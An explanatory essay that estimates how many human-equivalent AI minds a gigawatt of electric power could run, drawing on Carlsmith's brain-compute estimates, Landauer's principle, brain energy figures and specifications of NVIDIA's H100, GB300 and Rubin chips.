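# How many human-equivalent minds a given amount of power could run

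## From watts to workers: the calculation and its parts

The available electric power limits how much mental work computers can do at once. Several researchers have tried to estimate this limit by calculating how much computing a given amount of power can support, then dividing by the computing they think one person's thinking requires. The result is a number of human-equivalents, each of which is enough AI capacity to do one person's cognitive work at human speed, on tasks the AI can do. Published estimates differ by many powers of ten, largely because researchers disagree about how much computing a person's thinking requires.

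The number matters because it determines how large an AI workforce could be and how fast it could grow. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, from the research group Epoch AI, argues that a shortage of labour holds back economic growth, and that companies can double their stock of AI chips in a year, while nobody can double the human population that fast. If AI could fully substitute for human workers, the workforce could grow many times faster than it does now, and the economy with it. Full substitution is a big assumption, and counting AI workers doesn't test it. A smaller workforce might also matter a good deal if it all worked on AI itself. *Counting AGIs*, which estimates the first population of human-level AI systems, puts the number of people behind current AI progress between thousands and tens of thousands, so that many AI workers or more should speed up the research substantially.

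Estimates of this kind predate the data centres they now describe. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina. Robot-vision programs would need about 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second) to do what a retina does, and the brain is about 100,000 times as large, which gives 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second, for the whole brain. Moravec, a roboticist, expected cheap machines to reach that level in the 2020s. He focused on cheap machines because he thought nobody would tie up a twenty-million-dollar supercomputer to imitate one person when "millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available". The inventor Ray Kurzweil also used cost as the measure in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*. He assumed 10^16 calculations per second for one brain and 10^26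 for ten billion, and expected $1,000 to buy enough computing for one brain around 2023 and for ten billion around 2049. Both men knew that hardware alone would not be enough for a machine to think, and AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* quotes Kurzweil's caveat that computing capacity is "necessary but not sufficient".

Moravec and Kurzweil asked when computers would match the human brain, and at what price. We can instead start from watts and calculate how many human-equivalent minds a given amount of power could run. Power is a sensible starting point now that companies can build AI data centres only where they can get enough of it.

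### Power, operations and tokens

Power is the rate of using energy, and one watt is one joule per second. Seattle uses about 9 million megawatt-hours of electrical energy in a year. Dividing by the 8,760 hours in a year gives an average power of about one gigawatt, or a billion watts. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* uses this calculation to compare one large AI site with a city. Power is the quantity to use for minds that run continuously, and energy matters only when calculating how long they run.

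The usual measure of computing is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division on two numbers stored in a form of scientific notation. FLOP/s is the number of these per second. Carlsmith (2020) uses FLOP/s in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* but warns that it leaves a lot out. A computer also needs enough memory to hold the data it is working on and connections fast enough to move that data, or its arithmetic units sit idle. Carlsmith assumes enough of both in his estimates.

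Language models read and write tokens, word-pieces that average about three quarters of an English word. Running a model after it has been trained is called inference. By Epoch AI's rule of thumb, generating one token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter. Active parameters are the learned numbers the model uses to produce that token. A model with 100 billion active parameters therefore uses about 200 billion FLOP per token.

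No chip does useful arithmetic at its peak rate all the time. Utilization is the share of peak FLOP/s that does useful work, and Epoch AI assumes 5% to 30% for inference. The interface paper *From Chips to Grids* reports that whole clusters serving several clients are typically 30–40% busy, while cooling, networking and power conversion draw electricity even when the chips are idle.

That background draw is the reason to count all-in power, which is a chip's own consumption plus its share of the power used by everything around it. Epoch AI estimates a cluster's peak demand by multiplying the rated power of one chip by the number of chips, by 1.82 to cover processors, switches and storage, and by the site's power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is total facility power divided by the power its computing equipment uses. Facility power is 20–50% above equipment power at the sites Epoch AI covers,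 so PUE is between 1.2 and 1.5, and the two multipliers together come to between 2.2 and 2.7. Epoch AI uses 2.5 in its estimate for all the AI chips in the world, so a chip rated at 1,000 watts accounts for about 2,500 watts of demand on the grid.

### The formula

With those pieces the whole calculation fits on a line:

N = P × E × u / C

N is the number of human-equivalents running at once, and P is facility power in watts. E is the hardware's peak number of operations per joule the facility draws, so it already accounts for overhead power. The utilization u is a fraction between 0 and 1, and C is the FLOP/s that one human-equivalent needs. Watts are joules per second, so P × E is in FLOP/s, and dividing by C gives a number without units.

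For one gigawatt, P is 10^9. I set E at 10^12 FLOP per joule, a round figure a little below what Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI's Stargate Abilene site imply (2 × 10^21 FLOP/s on a planned 1.2 gigawatts). I set u at 0.2 and C at 10^15 FLOP/s, an amount Carlsmith thinks is more likely than not to be enough. The gigawatt then supports 10^21 FLOP/s of peak capacity, and a fifth of that does useful work. Dividing by C gives 200,000 human-equivalents per gigawatt, a unit that makes different counts comparable. Each one draws 5,000 watts. This would be a small addition to the world's labour force but an enormous one to the thousands or tens of thousands of people who work on advancing AI, provided the systems could do that work.

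The result is only as reliable as the estimate of C used to calculate it. Carlsmith finds anything from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible. The same gigawatt runs 20 million human-equivalents at the low end of that range and 2,000 at the high end.

The formula also shows how an AI workforce can grow. New power plants raise P, better chips raise E, better scheduling raises u, and more efficient models lower C. These gains multiply, so if P and E both double while C halves, N rises eightfold.

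Epoch AI notes that AI data centres typically draw an average of 60–80% of their capacity because of idle time and maintenance, so a site with a gigawatt of capacity typically uses 0.6–0.8 gigawatts on average. If P is the site's capacity, u has to account for the idle hours, or the count will be too high.

A human-equivalent can run for all 168 hours of the week, while a full-time worker works 40. One human-equivalent running nonstop therefore equals 168/40 = 4.2 full-time workers, and the 200,000 human-equivalents above equal 840,000. Epoch AI's count of "digital workers" falls between these two measures. Epoch divides the number of tokens OpenAI's GPT-5 generates in a day by the number a person would get through in eight hours, about 240,000 at a thinking speed of 380 words a minute. A system running nonstop at human speed counts as three digital workers rather than 4.2 because Epoch's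 daily comparison doesn't account for weekends off.

### Twenty watts, and the physical floor

People often compare such figures with the power a human brain uses, though sources differ somewhat on what that is. Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, use 12 watts. The more familiar figure is about 20 watts, as in *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence*. Herculano-Houzel (2011), in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, multiplied an average glucose cost per neuron by 86 billion neurons and got 516 kilocalories a day, or 25 watts. The neuroscientist Sharna Jamadar and colleagues concluded in a review that effortful tasks use only 5% more energy than rest, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025).

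At 20 watts, a gigawatt equals the power of 50 million brains. At 12 watts it would be 83 million, and at 25 watts 40 million. (Brains come with bodies, of course. Herculano-Houzel gives the brain about a fifth of the body's energy budget, so 20 watts of brain implies roughly 100 watts of person, and a gigawatt would sustain ten million people. In data-centre terms, 20 watts is the chip and 100 watts is the all-in figure.)

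The 50 million figure is a useful reference point, but it does not describe machines, because it comes from dividing one power by another without using E or C. An artificial human-equivalent draws C / (E × u) watts, which was 5,000 in the worked example. To match the brain's 20 watts with C at 10^15, hardware would have to deliver 5 × 10^13 useful operations per joule, 250 times what the example assumed. If C were only 10^12, the example's hardware would need 5 watts per human-equivalent, less than the brain uses. Whether machines need more or less power than brains therefore depends on C, which cannot be found by comparing their power use.

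The same gap weakens a popular comparison. *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies* compares one brain with the world's largest supercomputer and observes that the brain uses less than a millionth of the power. Stiefel and Coggan list the supercomputer Frontier at 21 million watts and 1.685 × 10^18 FLOP/s. If 10^15 FLOP/s is enough for a brain, Frontier can do the arithmetic for almost 1,700 brains at about 12,500 watts each, which is still several hundred times the power a brain uses.

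In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that a computer must release heat whenever it erases information. Erasing one bit, a single 0 or 1, takes at least k_B × T × ln 2 joules, where T is the absolute temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues, 2025) gives this minimum as 2.9 × 10^-21 joules per bit at room temperature and reports that modern computers use about a billion times more.

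Experiments support Landauer's principle, though some have doubted it. In *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle in erasure of nanomagnetic memory bits*, Hong, Lambson and colleagues (2014) erased bits stored in the magnetization direction of magnets less than 100 nanometres across. To erase the bits, they used one magnetic field to remove the barrier between the two possible directions and a second to push every magnet into the same one. At room temperature, the energy lost averaged 6.1 × 10^-21 joules per bit in one set of trials and 4.2 × 10^-21 in another. Both figures are above the minimum, as the principle requires, and within a small multiple of it. Hong and colleagues attribute the excess mainly to slight misalignments among the magnets. Their figures exclude the energy needed to generate the fields, which any practical device would also have to supply.

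Landauer's principle sets an upper limit on E. At room temperature, a gigawatt can power at most about 3 × 10^29 bit erasures a second, and the number of FLOP this allows depends on how many bits the hardware erases per operation. The limit applies only to erasure, so a reversible computer, which keeps enough information to run every step backwards, could in principle exceed it, but Chattopadhyay and colleagues add that practical limitations bring back some of the energy use.

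### What one unit of the count is

Nobody can fill in C without first deciding what to count, and people have counted quite different things.

One choice is simulated brains, computer models that reproduce the biology. C is then the computation needed to run the model in real time, and it increases as the model includes more of the cell's machinery. Stiefel and Coggan take this approach, extrapolating from a Swiss simulation of mouse brain tissue. They accept that a machine need not copy the brain's structure, but they maintain that it would have to do the same amount of computation, and they dismiss clever shortcuts in software.

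Carlsmith counts any system that matches a brain's performance on tasks such as reading a description of a hard software problem and writing code that solves it within an hour, regardless of how the system works. The definition deliberately leaves out consciousness, so a system could pass every such test without settling whether it experiences anything. Carlsmith compares estimating the required computing power to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge you know is made of steel. Studying the steel bridge may tell you how many bricks would be enough, but not the fewest you could use, and "the number of bricks equivalent to the old bridge" is not a well-defined quantity.

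Simulating a brain takes far more computation than matching what it does, even in a single author's estimates. Kurzweil estimates 10^16 calculations per second to reproduce what the brain's regions do, but 10^19 to simulate the important nonlinear behaviour of every neuron and connection. Using the higher figure would cut the number of minds a given amount of power could run by a factor of 1,000. Moravec's estimate comes to about 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which he concedes is probably too few to simulate one. It relies on efficient programs that imitate what thousands of neurons do together, the kind of shortcut Stiefel and Coggan rule out.

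C can also be estimated from work done instead of from the brain, as Epoch AI does by counting tokens. C is then the number of tokens a person gets through per second multiplied by the FLOP per token. A thinking speed of 380 words a minute is about 8.4 tokens a second, so at 200 billion FLOP per token, C is roughly 1.7 × 10^12 FLOP/s, nearly 600 times less than the 10^15 in the worked example. This method depends on a conversion rate between a model's tokens and a person's thoughts, which Epoch AI treats as uncertain and which varies with the task. It also covers only work that current models can do.

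Estimates of AI work have to separate the number of copies from their speed. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that a leading company will run about a million copies of its AI at 50 times human thinking speed by the end of 2027. That is 50 million human-equivalents, but a million copies at that speed could finish a long chain of dependent steps much sooner than 50 million workers at human speed. The forecast equates 50 times human speed with 500 words a second, which implies a human speed of 600 words a minute, over 50% faster than the 380 that Epoch AI assumes.

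## How much computation matches a human brain

The usual source for C, the FLOP/s that one human-equivalent needs, is Carlsmith's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. He consulted more than 30 experts and estimated C in four ways. He added up the computation done by the brain's cells, scaled up from parts of the brain that machines can already imitate, calculated how much computation the brain's energy supply could support, and compared how fast brains and computers move data.

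### Counting spikes

Carlsmith relies most on what he calls the mechanistic method, which involves estimating how much computation it takes to model the brain's cells in enough detail to reproduce what the brain can do. Neurons, the brain's main signalling cells, communicate through brief electrical pulses called spikes, which travel down a long fibre to synapses, the cell's junctions with other neurons. A spike that reaches a synapse can release chemicals that make the next neuron slightly more or less likely to fire its own spike, and the size of this effect is the synapse's weight.

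Simulating all the chemistry inside neurons would take far too much computation (one rough estimate for tracking single molecules is 10^43 FLOP/s). Carlsmith avoids this by modelling only what passes between cells. A model can leave out any process inside a cell that never changes the signals the cell sends, because that process can't affect what the person says or does. For processes that do change the signals, the model only has to get the signals right, and it can use any shortcut that works.

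The brain has about 10^11 neurons and somewhere between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses. Suppose each neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second. The number of spikes reaching synapses every second is then between

10^14 × 0.1 = 10^13

and

10^15 × 1 = 10^15.

That firing rate is lower than the 10 or even 100 spikes a second that earlier estimates often used. Neurons can fire that fast, but the brain can't supply the energy to sustain it. Lennie (2003), whose figures Carlsmith relies on, calculated from the energy each spike uses that neurons in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, average about 0.16 spikes a second. An average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Recorded rates tend to be higher, perhaps because electrodes pick up the active cells and miss the quiet ones. One estimate is that over 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex hardly fire. Carlsmith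 still thinks 10 spikes a second is possible, which would raise the top of his range tenfold.

In the simplest model, each spike arriving at a synapse takes one FLOP, because it changes the receiving neuron's voltage by the synapse's weight, which is a single addition. Low precision is enough, since most estimates of the information in a synapse's weight are around five bits or fewer, against 32 in a standard FLOP. Real synapses sometimes fail to release anything, and the effect of a spike builds and fades over some 20 milliseconds, for which Sarpeshkar (2010) allows 40 FLOP. Carlsmith uses 100 FLOP as his high figure. At 10^13 to 10^15 spikes per second and 1 to 100 FLOP per spike, synapses therefore take 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

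Each neuron also has to turn its inputs into spikes, and simulating this takes about as much computation as simulating its synapses. Each neuron has at least 1,000 synapses, but a synapse in this calculation needs computation only when a spike arrives, about once a second at most. A model neuron typically needs an update every millisecond or so, whether or not a spike has arrived. The total depends on how detailed the neuron model is.

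| Model of one neuron | Cost | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, a simple unit from artificial neural networks that outputs its summed input, or zero if the sum is negative | 1 FLOP every 10 ms | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich model, two equations that reproduce many known firing patterns | 13 FLOP every 1 ms | about 10^15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model, a classic set of equations for the currents through a neuron's membrane | 120 FLOP every 0.1 ms | about 10^17 |

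Carlsmith thinks the Hodgkin–Huxley model is more detailed than necessary for reproducing what the brain can do, and guesses that many computational neuroscientists would agree. He uses it as his high end, so his estimate for neurons also ranges from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

Learning, which changes the weights, also takes computation, but nobody knows what rule the brain uses. In artificial networks, the standard method (passing errors backwards through the network and adjusting each weight) roughly doubles the computation needed to run the network. The simplest biological rules, which strengthen or weaken a synapse according to the activity on either side of it, take perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update. The brain's energy use is also some evidence for a modest figure, since more than half of the energy in the neocortex goes on ordinary signalling, leaving less than half for learning and everything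 else. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP per spike for learning and counts it among his largest uncertainties.

Carlsmith adds no computation for the brain's other signals. Neurons also release larger molecules that drift through the tissue and affect whole groups of cells, but they do so rarely, by one estimate releasing one packet for every 400 spikes. Glial cells, which are about as numerous as neurons and were long thought only to support them, seem to process some information too. But by one estimate he cites, a non-neuronal cell uses about 3% of the energy a neuron does, and even if glia needed as much computation per cell as neurons, they would only double the total.

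Carlsmith gives nearly the same range for synapses, neurons and learning because, as he explains, he didn't estimate them independently. He started from one FLOP per spike and then checked how many complications a hundredfold increase would cover. The range of 10^13 to 10^17 therefore describes which models seem good enough to him, and its ends are not statistical bounds.

The most influential assumption is that an inactive synapse requires no computation. Some brain simulations update every synapse at every time-step, which takes 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s at one-millisecond steps, even at one FLOP per update. Artificial networks have a similar problem, because much of the computation on ordinary chips is multiplication by zero. Carlsmith treats this as an engineering matter, which seems fair when asking how much computation would suffice in principle. But an estimate of how many minds real chips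 could run has to include the wasted operations, either through a higher C or through lower utilization.

### One neuron as a deep network

The best evidence that even 10^17 FLOP/s is far too low comes from dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives most of its inputs. Dendrites can produce spikes of their own, which the simple models leave out by treating them as wires. In one set of recordings from living animals, dendrites produced five to ten times as many spikes as the cell body. If every branch does some calculating, a neuron is more like a small artificial network than a single unit in one. Tim Dettmers (2015, cited in Carlsmith) estimated about 10^21 FLOP/s for the whole brain, allowing for possible computation in dendrites and other neural mechanisms.

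Beniaguev and colleagues (2020) fed random synaptic inputs to a detailed computer model of one cortical neuron and trained artificial networks to predict its voltage and spikes millisecond by millisecond. The network that succeeded had seven layers with 128 channels each. When they removed the currents that flow through one kind of receptor, the NMDA receptor, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough. The need for a deeper network therefore had an identifiable biological source, which makes the result harder to dismiss.

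Carlsmith estimates the cost of running the larger network. Its first layer needs about 5.7 million multiply-and-add steps for each millisecond of the neuron's activity, and the other six layers need 3.4 million between them. Rounding up to 10 million, and counting each step as two FLOP, gives

10^7 × 2 × 1,000 = 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s

for one neuron, more than 10,000 times the cost of the Hodgkin–Huxley model. For 10^11 neurons it comes to 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

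There are good reasons not to put this straight into the formula. Seven layers worked, but Beniaguev and colleagues expect that a more thorough search would find a smaller network. They also required very exact predictions of voltage and timing, and nobody knows whether thinking depends on such precision. Finally, the computation needed to predict a system may not match what the system can do. Carlsmith points out that it may take a supercomputer to predict a hurricane, but this doesn't mean a hurricane can do what a supercomputer does. Beniaguev and colleagues suggested testing this directly by teaching a living neuron to do something that a seven-layer network can do, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would make the high estimates much more plausible, but Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised Open Philanthropy, was very sceptical that the experiment would work.

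Dario Amodei, another of the technical advisers, argued more generally that dendrites can't add much computation. A neuron that adds up 1,000 inputs (1,000 FLOP) and passes the sum through one nonlinear function (10 FLOP) uses 1,010 FLOP. If the inputs are divided among ten branches, each with its own nonlinear function, the total rises only to 1,120. Dendrites form a tree, so there can't be more branching points than inputs, and even in the extreme case the total rises about elevenfold.

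The tree argument holds if the model already processes every input at every time-step. Carlsmith notes that his own estimate counts computation at a synapse only when a spike arrives. If the branches still need an update every millisecond, a few hundred of them per neuron could raise that estimate a hundredfold or more. Several experts liked the tree argument and one rejected it. The argument narrows the gap between the simple models and the figure of 10^21 but doesn't close it.

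### Why the count could be far too high

Counting a system's parts can overestimate its computation as badly as it can underestimate it. Carlsmith illustrates this with Nvidia's V100 chip, which has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and a clock that ticks about 10^9 times a second. Someone who didn't know how the chip worked might assume one FLOP per transistor per tick and conclude that matching it would take 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The chip performs about 10^14 FLOP/s, so the estimate is about 200,000 times too high.

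A synapse may be more like a transistor than like an arithmetic unit, which is built from many transistors. Neurons are unreliable, and the brain seems to compensate by having many of them carry the same signal. Recordings suggest that the joint activity of several thousand neighbouring neurons varies in only about ten independent ways. A computer doesn't have this noise, so it could perhaps track those ten quantities instead of simulating each neuron.

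A programmer who understood the brain's method would not have to copy its parts, and so might need even less computation. Suppose, as a crude but respectable simplification, that synapses sit on a dendrite in clusters of ten, and that a cluster has an effect only when all ten receive a spike at once. The mechanistic count then includes ten additions where the brain has made one yes-or-no test. Or suppose that the hundred or so neurons in a minicolumn, a narrow vertical stack of cells in the cortex, work together as one unit. Neurons are so slow that the brain has to spread a calculation across many of them, whereas a chip could run the same few steps in sequence within a handful of clock ticks. Reductions by factors of ten or a hundred soon bring the requirement below 10^13.

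Nobody knows what a minicolumn computes, or whether the clusters on a dendrite act independently, so the argument gives a reason to expect savings but no way to estimate their size. Modelling at too coarse a level might also produce something that doesn't work at all, which Carlsmith calls "underkill". He still finds the case for smaller numbers more persuasive than the case for larger ones, though he grants that it's generally easier to show that an amount is enough than that it is necessary.

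An AI that only does desk work might not need an equivalent of the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. A few people live without one, in some reported cases with little effect on their intelligence. Leaving it out would save only a little computation, even though it holds about 80% of the brain's neurons. It accounts for about 10% of the brain's mass, less than 10% of its energy use, and probably a modest share of its synapses, which account for most of the computation in many versions of the estimate.

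### Scaling up from the eye

Moravec's method avoids neurons almost entirely. Carlsmith calls this the functional method: find a part of the brain whose job a machine can already do, see what the machine needs, and multiply. Moravec's 1,000 MIPS for the retina comes from the million or so fibres that carry its output to the brain. He allowed each fibre ten detections of an edge or a movement every second, since people can't tell separate images apart much faster than that, and from his experience with robot vision he put one detection at 100 calculations:

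10^6 × 10 × 100 = 10^9 calculations per second.

Moravec multiplies his estimate for the retina by 100,000 to account for the brain's greater mass and volume, which gives 10^14 for the whole brain. Scaling by neurons instead gives a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, and scaling by synapses gives up to a million, so Carlsmith's range is 10^12 to 10^15.

This estimate is attractive because it is based on programs that do a real job, so it leaves out biological detail that may not matter. Moravec answered the objection that the retina is a simple organ by arguing that vision matters so much to survival that evolution has probably packed more computing into the retina than into average brain tissue. If so, scaling up from the retina would overstate the total. Barak Pearlmutter, one of the experts Carlsmith consulted, expected Moravec's estimates of the computing needed for robot vision to be accurate.

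However, the retina does more than find edges and movement. It anticipates where a moving object will be, signals when something expected fails to appear, adjusts to enormous changes in brightness, and suppresses vision while the eye jumps. Two more recent models are meant to capture all of this at once by predicting the spikes that the retina sends to the brain. Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) trained a network on salamander retinas, and its predictions had a correlation of more than 0.7 with the real responses, compared with about 0.8 between the retina's own repeated responses. Batty and colleagues (2017) did similar work with primates. Carlsmith roughly estimates that the two networks need about 10^7 and 10^8 FLOP/s for each output cell, or 10^13 and 10^14 for a whole retina. Scaling these figures up to the whole brain gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s.

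So two estimates for the same retinal tissue differ by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000. It would be odd if the jobs Moravec left out needed that much more computation than the ones he included. The salamander network also looks inefficient beside ordinary image-recognition software. It uses about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s on black-and-white patches 50 pixels across, while EfficientNet-B2 uses half that to sort ten full-colour images a second, each with far more pixels, into 1,000 categories. Carlsmith treats the retinal networks as weak evidence that his range is too low. They seem to be a better guide to the computation needed to reproduce spikes than to the computation needed to see, and only the second matters for C.

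Another estimate starts from EfficientNet-B2 and scales up from the visual cortex to the whole brain. EfficientNet-B2 needs about 10^9 FLOP per image, or 10^10 FLOP/s at the ten images a second that people can recognise. People recognise things more reliably and in far more categories, so Carlsmith multiplies by 100 in his middle case, which gives 10^12 FLOP/s. He then guesses that this kind of recognition takes up 1% of the visual cortex. The visual cortex has roughly 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons, so the recognition takes up between 0.01% and 0.1% of the brain. Dividing 10^12 by those shares gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain. With more generous or more cautious guesses, the answer ranges from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

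Carlsmith says he made up several of these inputs. The worst is the share of the visual cortex, because the region also deals with movement, prediction and learning, and it may be meaningless to ask how much of it an image classifier replaces. He compares this to asking "what fraction of a horse's legs does a wheelbarrow automate?" He still treats the result as weak evidence that 10^17 isn't much too low. A much higher estimate would require assuming that the classifier does only about a thousandth of the work of a system that could replace 1% of the primary visual cortex.

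### What twenty watts can pay for

The brain's energy supply might set a ceiling that doesn't depend on understanding how the brain works. Landauer's minimum for erasing a bit is about 3 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature, hardly more than at room temperature, so twenty watts pays for at most

20 / (3 × 10^-21) ≈ 7 × 10^21 bit erasures a second.

The maximum FLOP/s would be lower for an ordinary computer running on 20 watts at this temperature. An 8-bit FLOP takes two 8-bit numbers and produces one, so it erases at least eight bits unless the machine saves an input. That reduces the maximum to about 10^21 FLOP/s. Current digital designs for multiplying two such numbers erase about 500 bits, which reduces it to about 10^19.

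The brain is not an ordinary computer, however, and its erasures cap the FLOP/s needed to match it only if two further assumptions hold. Each useful step in the brain must erase at least one bit, or dissipate as much energy as erasing one would, and a single FLOP must be enough to reproduce what that step contributes. Landauer's principle guarantees neither. Splitting a large number into its two prime factors takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, yet it needn't erase anything, since multiplying the factors gives the number back. In principle, any computation can run while erasing almost nothing.

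Several of the experts Carlsmith asked were confident that the computation needed to match a brain is still orders of magnitude below this ceiling, though not all agreed. He is persuaded by how far the brain's parts are from the physical minimum. One spike in the cortex dissipates at least about 10 billion times the Landauer energy. Machines that compute without erasing would need extraordinarily delicate engineering, whereas the brain is warm and noisy and relies on molecules drifting across gaps.

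A similar argument uses ATP, the molecule that supplies most of the energy in cells. Twenty watts corresponds to about 2 × 10^20 ATP molecules a second. To match the 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s that the scaled-up network of Beniaguev and colleagues requires, the brain would have to do the equivalent of ten FLOP per molecule. Dettmers's figure implies about five. Christiano told Carlsmith he was very confident that the brain needs at least ten molecules for anything as useful as one FLOP. That would limit the brain to about 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, a hundredth of what the scaled-up network requires.

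The brain's energy use doesn't quite rule out the high estimates, because a physical process can sometimes use little energy to do what a digital computer needs many operations to imitate. Two currents that meet in a wire, for instance, add together with no extra energy. If thinking depends on many such processes, reproducing it could take more FLOP than the brain takes steps. Carlsmith thinks this is unlikely, but he also admits that by this stage his argument relies very little on Landauer's principle.

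### Moving and storing information

How fast the brain moves information might also indicate how much it computes, though Carlsmith considers this approach only briefly. Christiano roughly estimates that the brain moves 10^9 bytes a second over long distances and 10^11 between nearby neurons. A V100 chip exchanges 3 × 10^11 bytes a second with external devices and 10^12 with its own memory. If brains and chips have similar ratios of communication to arithmetic, the brain should need no more than the V100's 10^14 FLOP/s.

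AI Impacts made the same kind of comparison with supercomputers and got a higher estimate. It used a standard test of how quickly a machine can follow links through a large random network, and found that eight leading machines performed 500 to 600 FLOP per link. Treating each spike at a synapse as following one link gives 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s for the brain. Neither estimate deserves much weight, in part because chip design and evolution have different constraints.

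A single V100 looks much less adequate once memory is considered. If each synapse stores about one byte, the brain holds 10^14 to 10^15 bytes, and Carlsmith calculates that storing that much would take between 3,000 and 30,000 V100s. At 300 watts a chip, even 3,000 chips would draw 900 kilowatts, although the brain's arithmetic might need only ten. When Izhikevich ran a simulation on the scale of the human brain, he had no room for the 10,000 terabytes of synaptic weights, so his program had to regenerate the brain's anatomy at every time-step.

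An AI might not need that much memory. A synapse takes part in calculations as well as storing a value, so a fact used in a thousand different calculations may need a thousand synapses in a brain but only one entry in a computer. Language models already store much of what educated people know in a small fraction of 10^14 bytes. Many running copies of a model can also share one stored set of weights, which brains can't do. Memory therefore may not determine how many minds can run, but a figure for C in FLOP/s can't settle whether it does.

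### Enough, more likely than not

Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough for a machine to match the brain's performance, given suitable software, which he warns could be very hard to produce. He thinks it unlikely (under 10%) that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is required. These figures are amounts that would suffice, and in a shorter account, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), Carlsmith adds that the minimum needed could be lower than every estimate he considers.

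Carlsmith gives a median of around 10^15 FLOP/s for running one particular, fairly brain-like type of model, but he warns that even this isn't the brain's unique equivalent in FLOP/s, so 10^15 shouldn't be read as a best estimate of what the brain does. The figure also depends on software that nobody had when he wrote. Real AI systems might need more than 10^15 because their designers haven't found the efficient method, or less because they have found a better one than the brain's. Dividing by 10^15 assumes software about as efficient as a decent model of the brain would be.

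Carlsmith, whose training is in philosophy, also didn't try to find a representative sample of experts. Some were recommended by others or had connections with Open Philanthropy, and he says his selection process plausibly favoured people sympathetic to low figures. Several told him that opinions on this subject, sometimes including their own, depend heavily on gut feeling and the tradition a person trained in. Because there is so little decisive evidence, experts' conclusions largely depend on whether they start from simple models and want proof that more detail matters, or start from the full complexity of the cell and want proof that any of it can be left out.

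Even a chance of less than 10% matters here, because if matching a human brain takes 10^21 FLOP/s, the gigawatt in the worked example couldn't run even one human-equivalent, instead of 200,000.

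## One gigawatt of today's AI chips

Chip specifications supply most of the formula's remaining inputs, and they are far less uncertain than C. The worked example assumed 10^12 operations per joule. Real chips doing 16-bit arithmetic come within a factor of two of that, though the number of bits matters considerably.

### Three chips

The industry still usually counts computing power in H100s, a chip NVIDIA launched in 2022. The GB300 followed in 2025 and comes in racks of 72 chips. The newest chip, the Rubin, also comes in a 72-chip rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, which NVIDIA now lists as available.

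| | H100 | GB300 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak FLOP/s at 16 bits | 10^15 | 2.5 × 10^15 | 4 × 10^15 |
| Peak FLOP/s at 8 bits | 2 × 10^15 | 5 × 10^15 | 1.75 × 10^16 |
| Peak FLOP/s at 4 bits | none | 1.5 × 10^16 | 3.5 × 10^16 |
| Rated power of the chip | 700 W | 1,400 W | 1,800–2,300 W |
| All-in power | 1.4 kW | 2.1 kW | 2.5 kW |
| Chips per gigawatt | 700,000 | 470,000 | 400,000 |
| Memory | 80 GB | 278 GB | 288 GB |
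| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s |

Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives the H100 up to 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP/s per watt at 16 bits, or about 10^15 FLOP/s at its rated 700 watts. The H100's memory figures come from SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, and the GB300 column comes from SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*. The Rubin column comes from NVIDIA, except for its rated power, which comes from AgentWiki, a weaker source.

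Manufacturers often advertise higher speeds than those in the table. NVIDIA's advertised 5 × 10^16 FLOP/s for a Rubin at 4 bits is a "sparse" figure, which applies only when the chip can skip part of the work because some of the numbers are zero. NVIDIA also lists 8-bit and 16-bit speeds for the GB300 rack that are twice those in the table. The table uses "dense" figures, which don't depend on skipping any work.

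### How many chips a gigawatt feeds

All-in power is the least certain row. Epoch AI's multipliers for everything around the chips combine to 2.44 at a site's peak, which would put an H100 at 1.7 kilowatts and a GB300 at 3.4. SemiAnalysis, which also includes the host processor, network cards and a share of the cooling, gets 2.12 kilowatts for the GB300. Epoch AI took its multipliers mainly from the GB300's predecessor, the GB200, which has a lower rated power, and there's no strong reason to expect the power used around the chip to rise in proportion to the chip's rating. The H100's 1.4 kilowatts is a round figure, twice the chip's rating.

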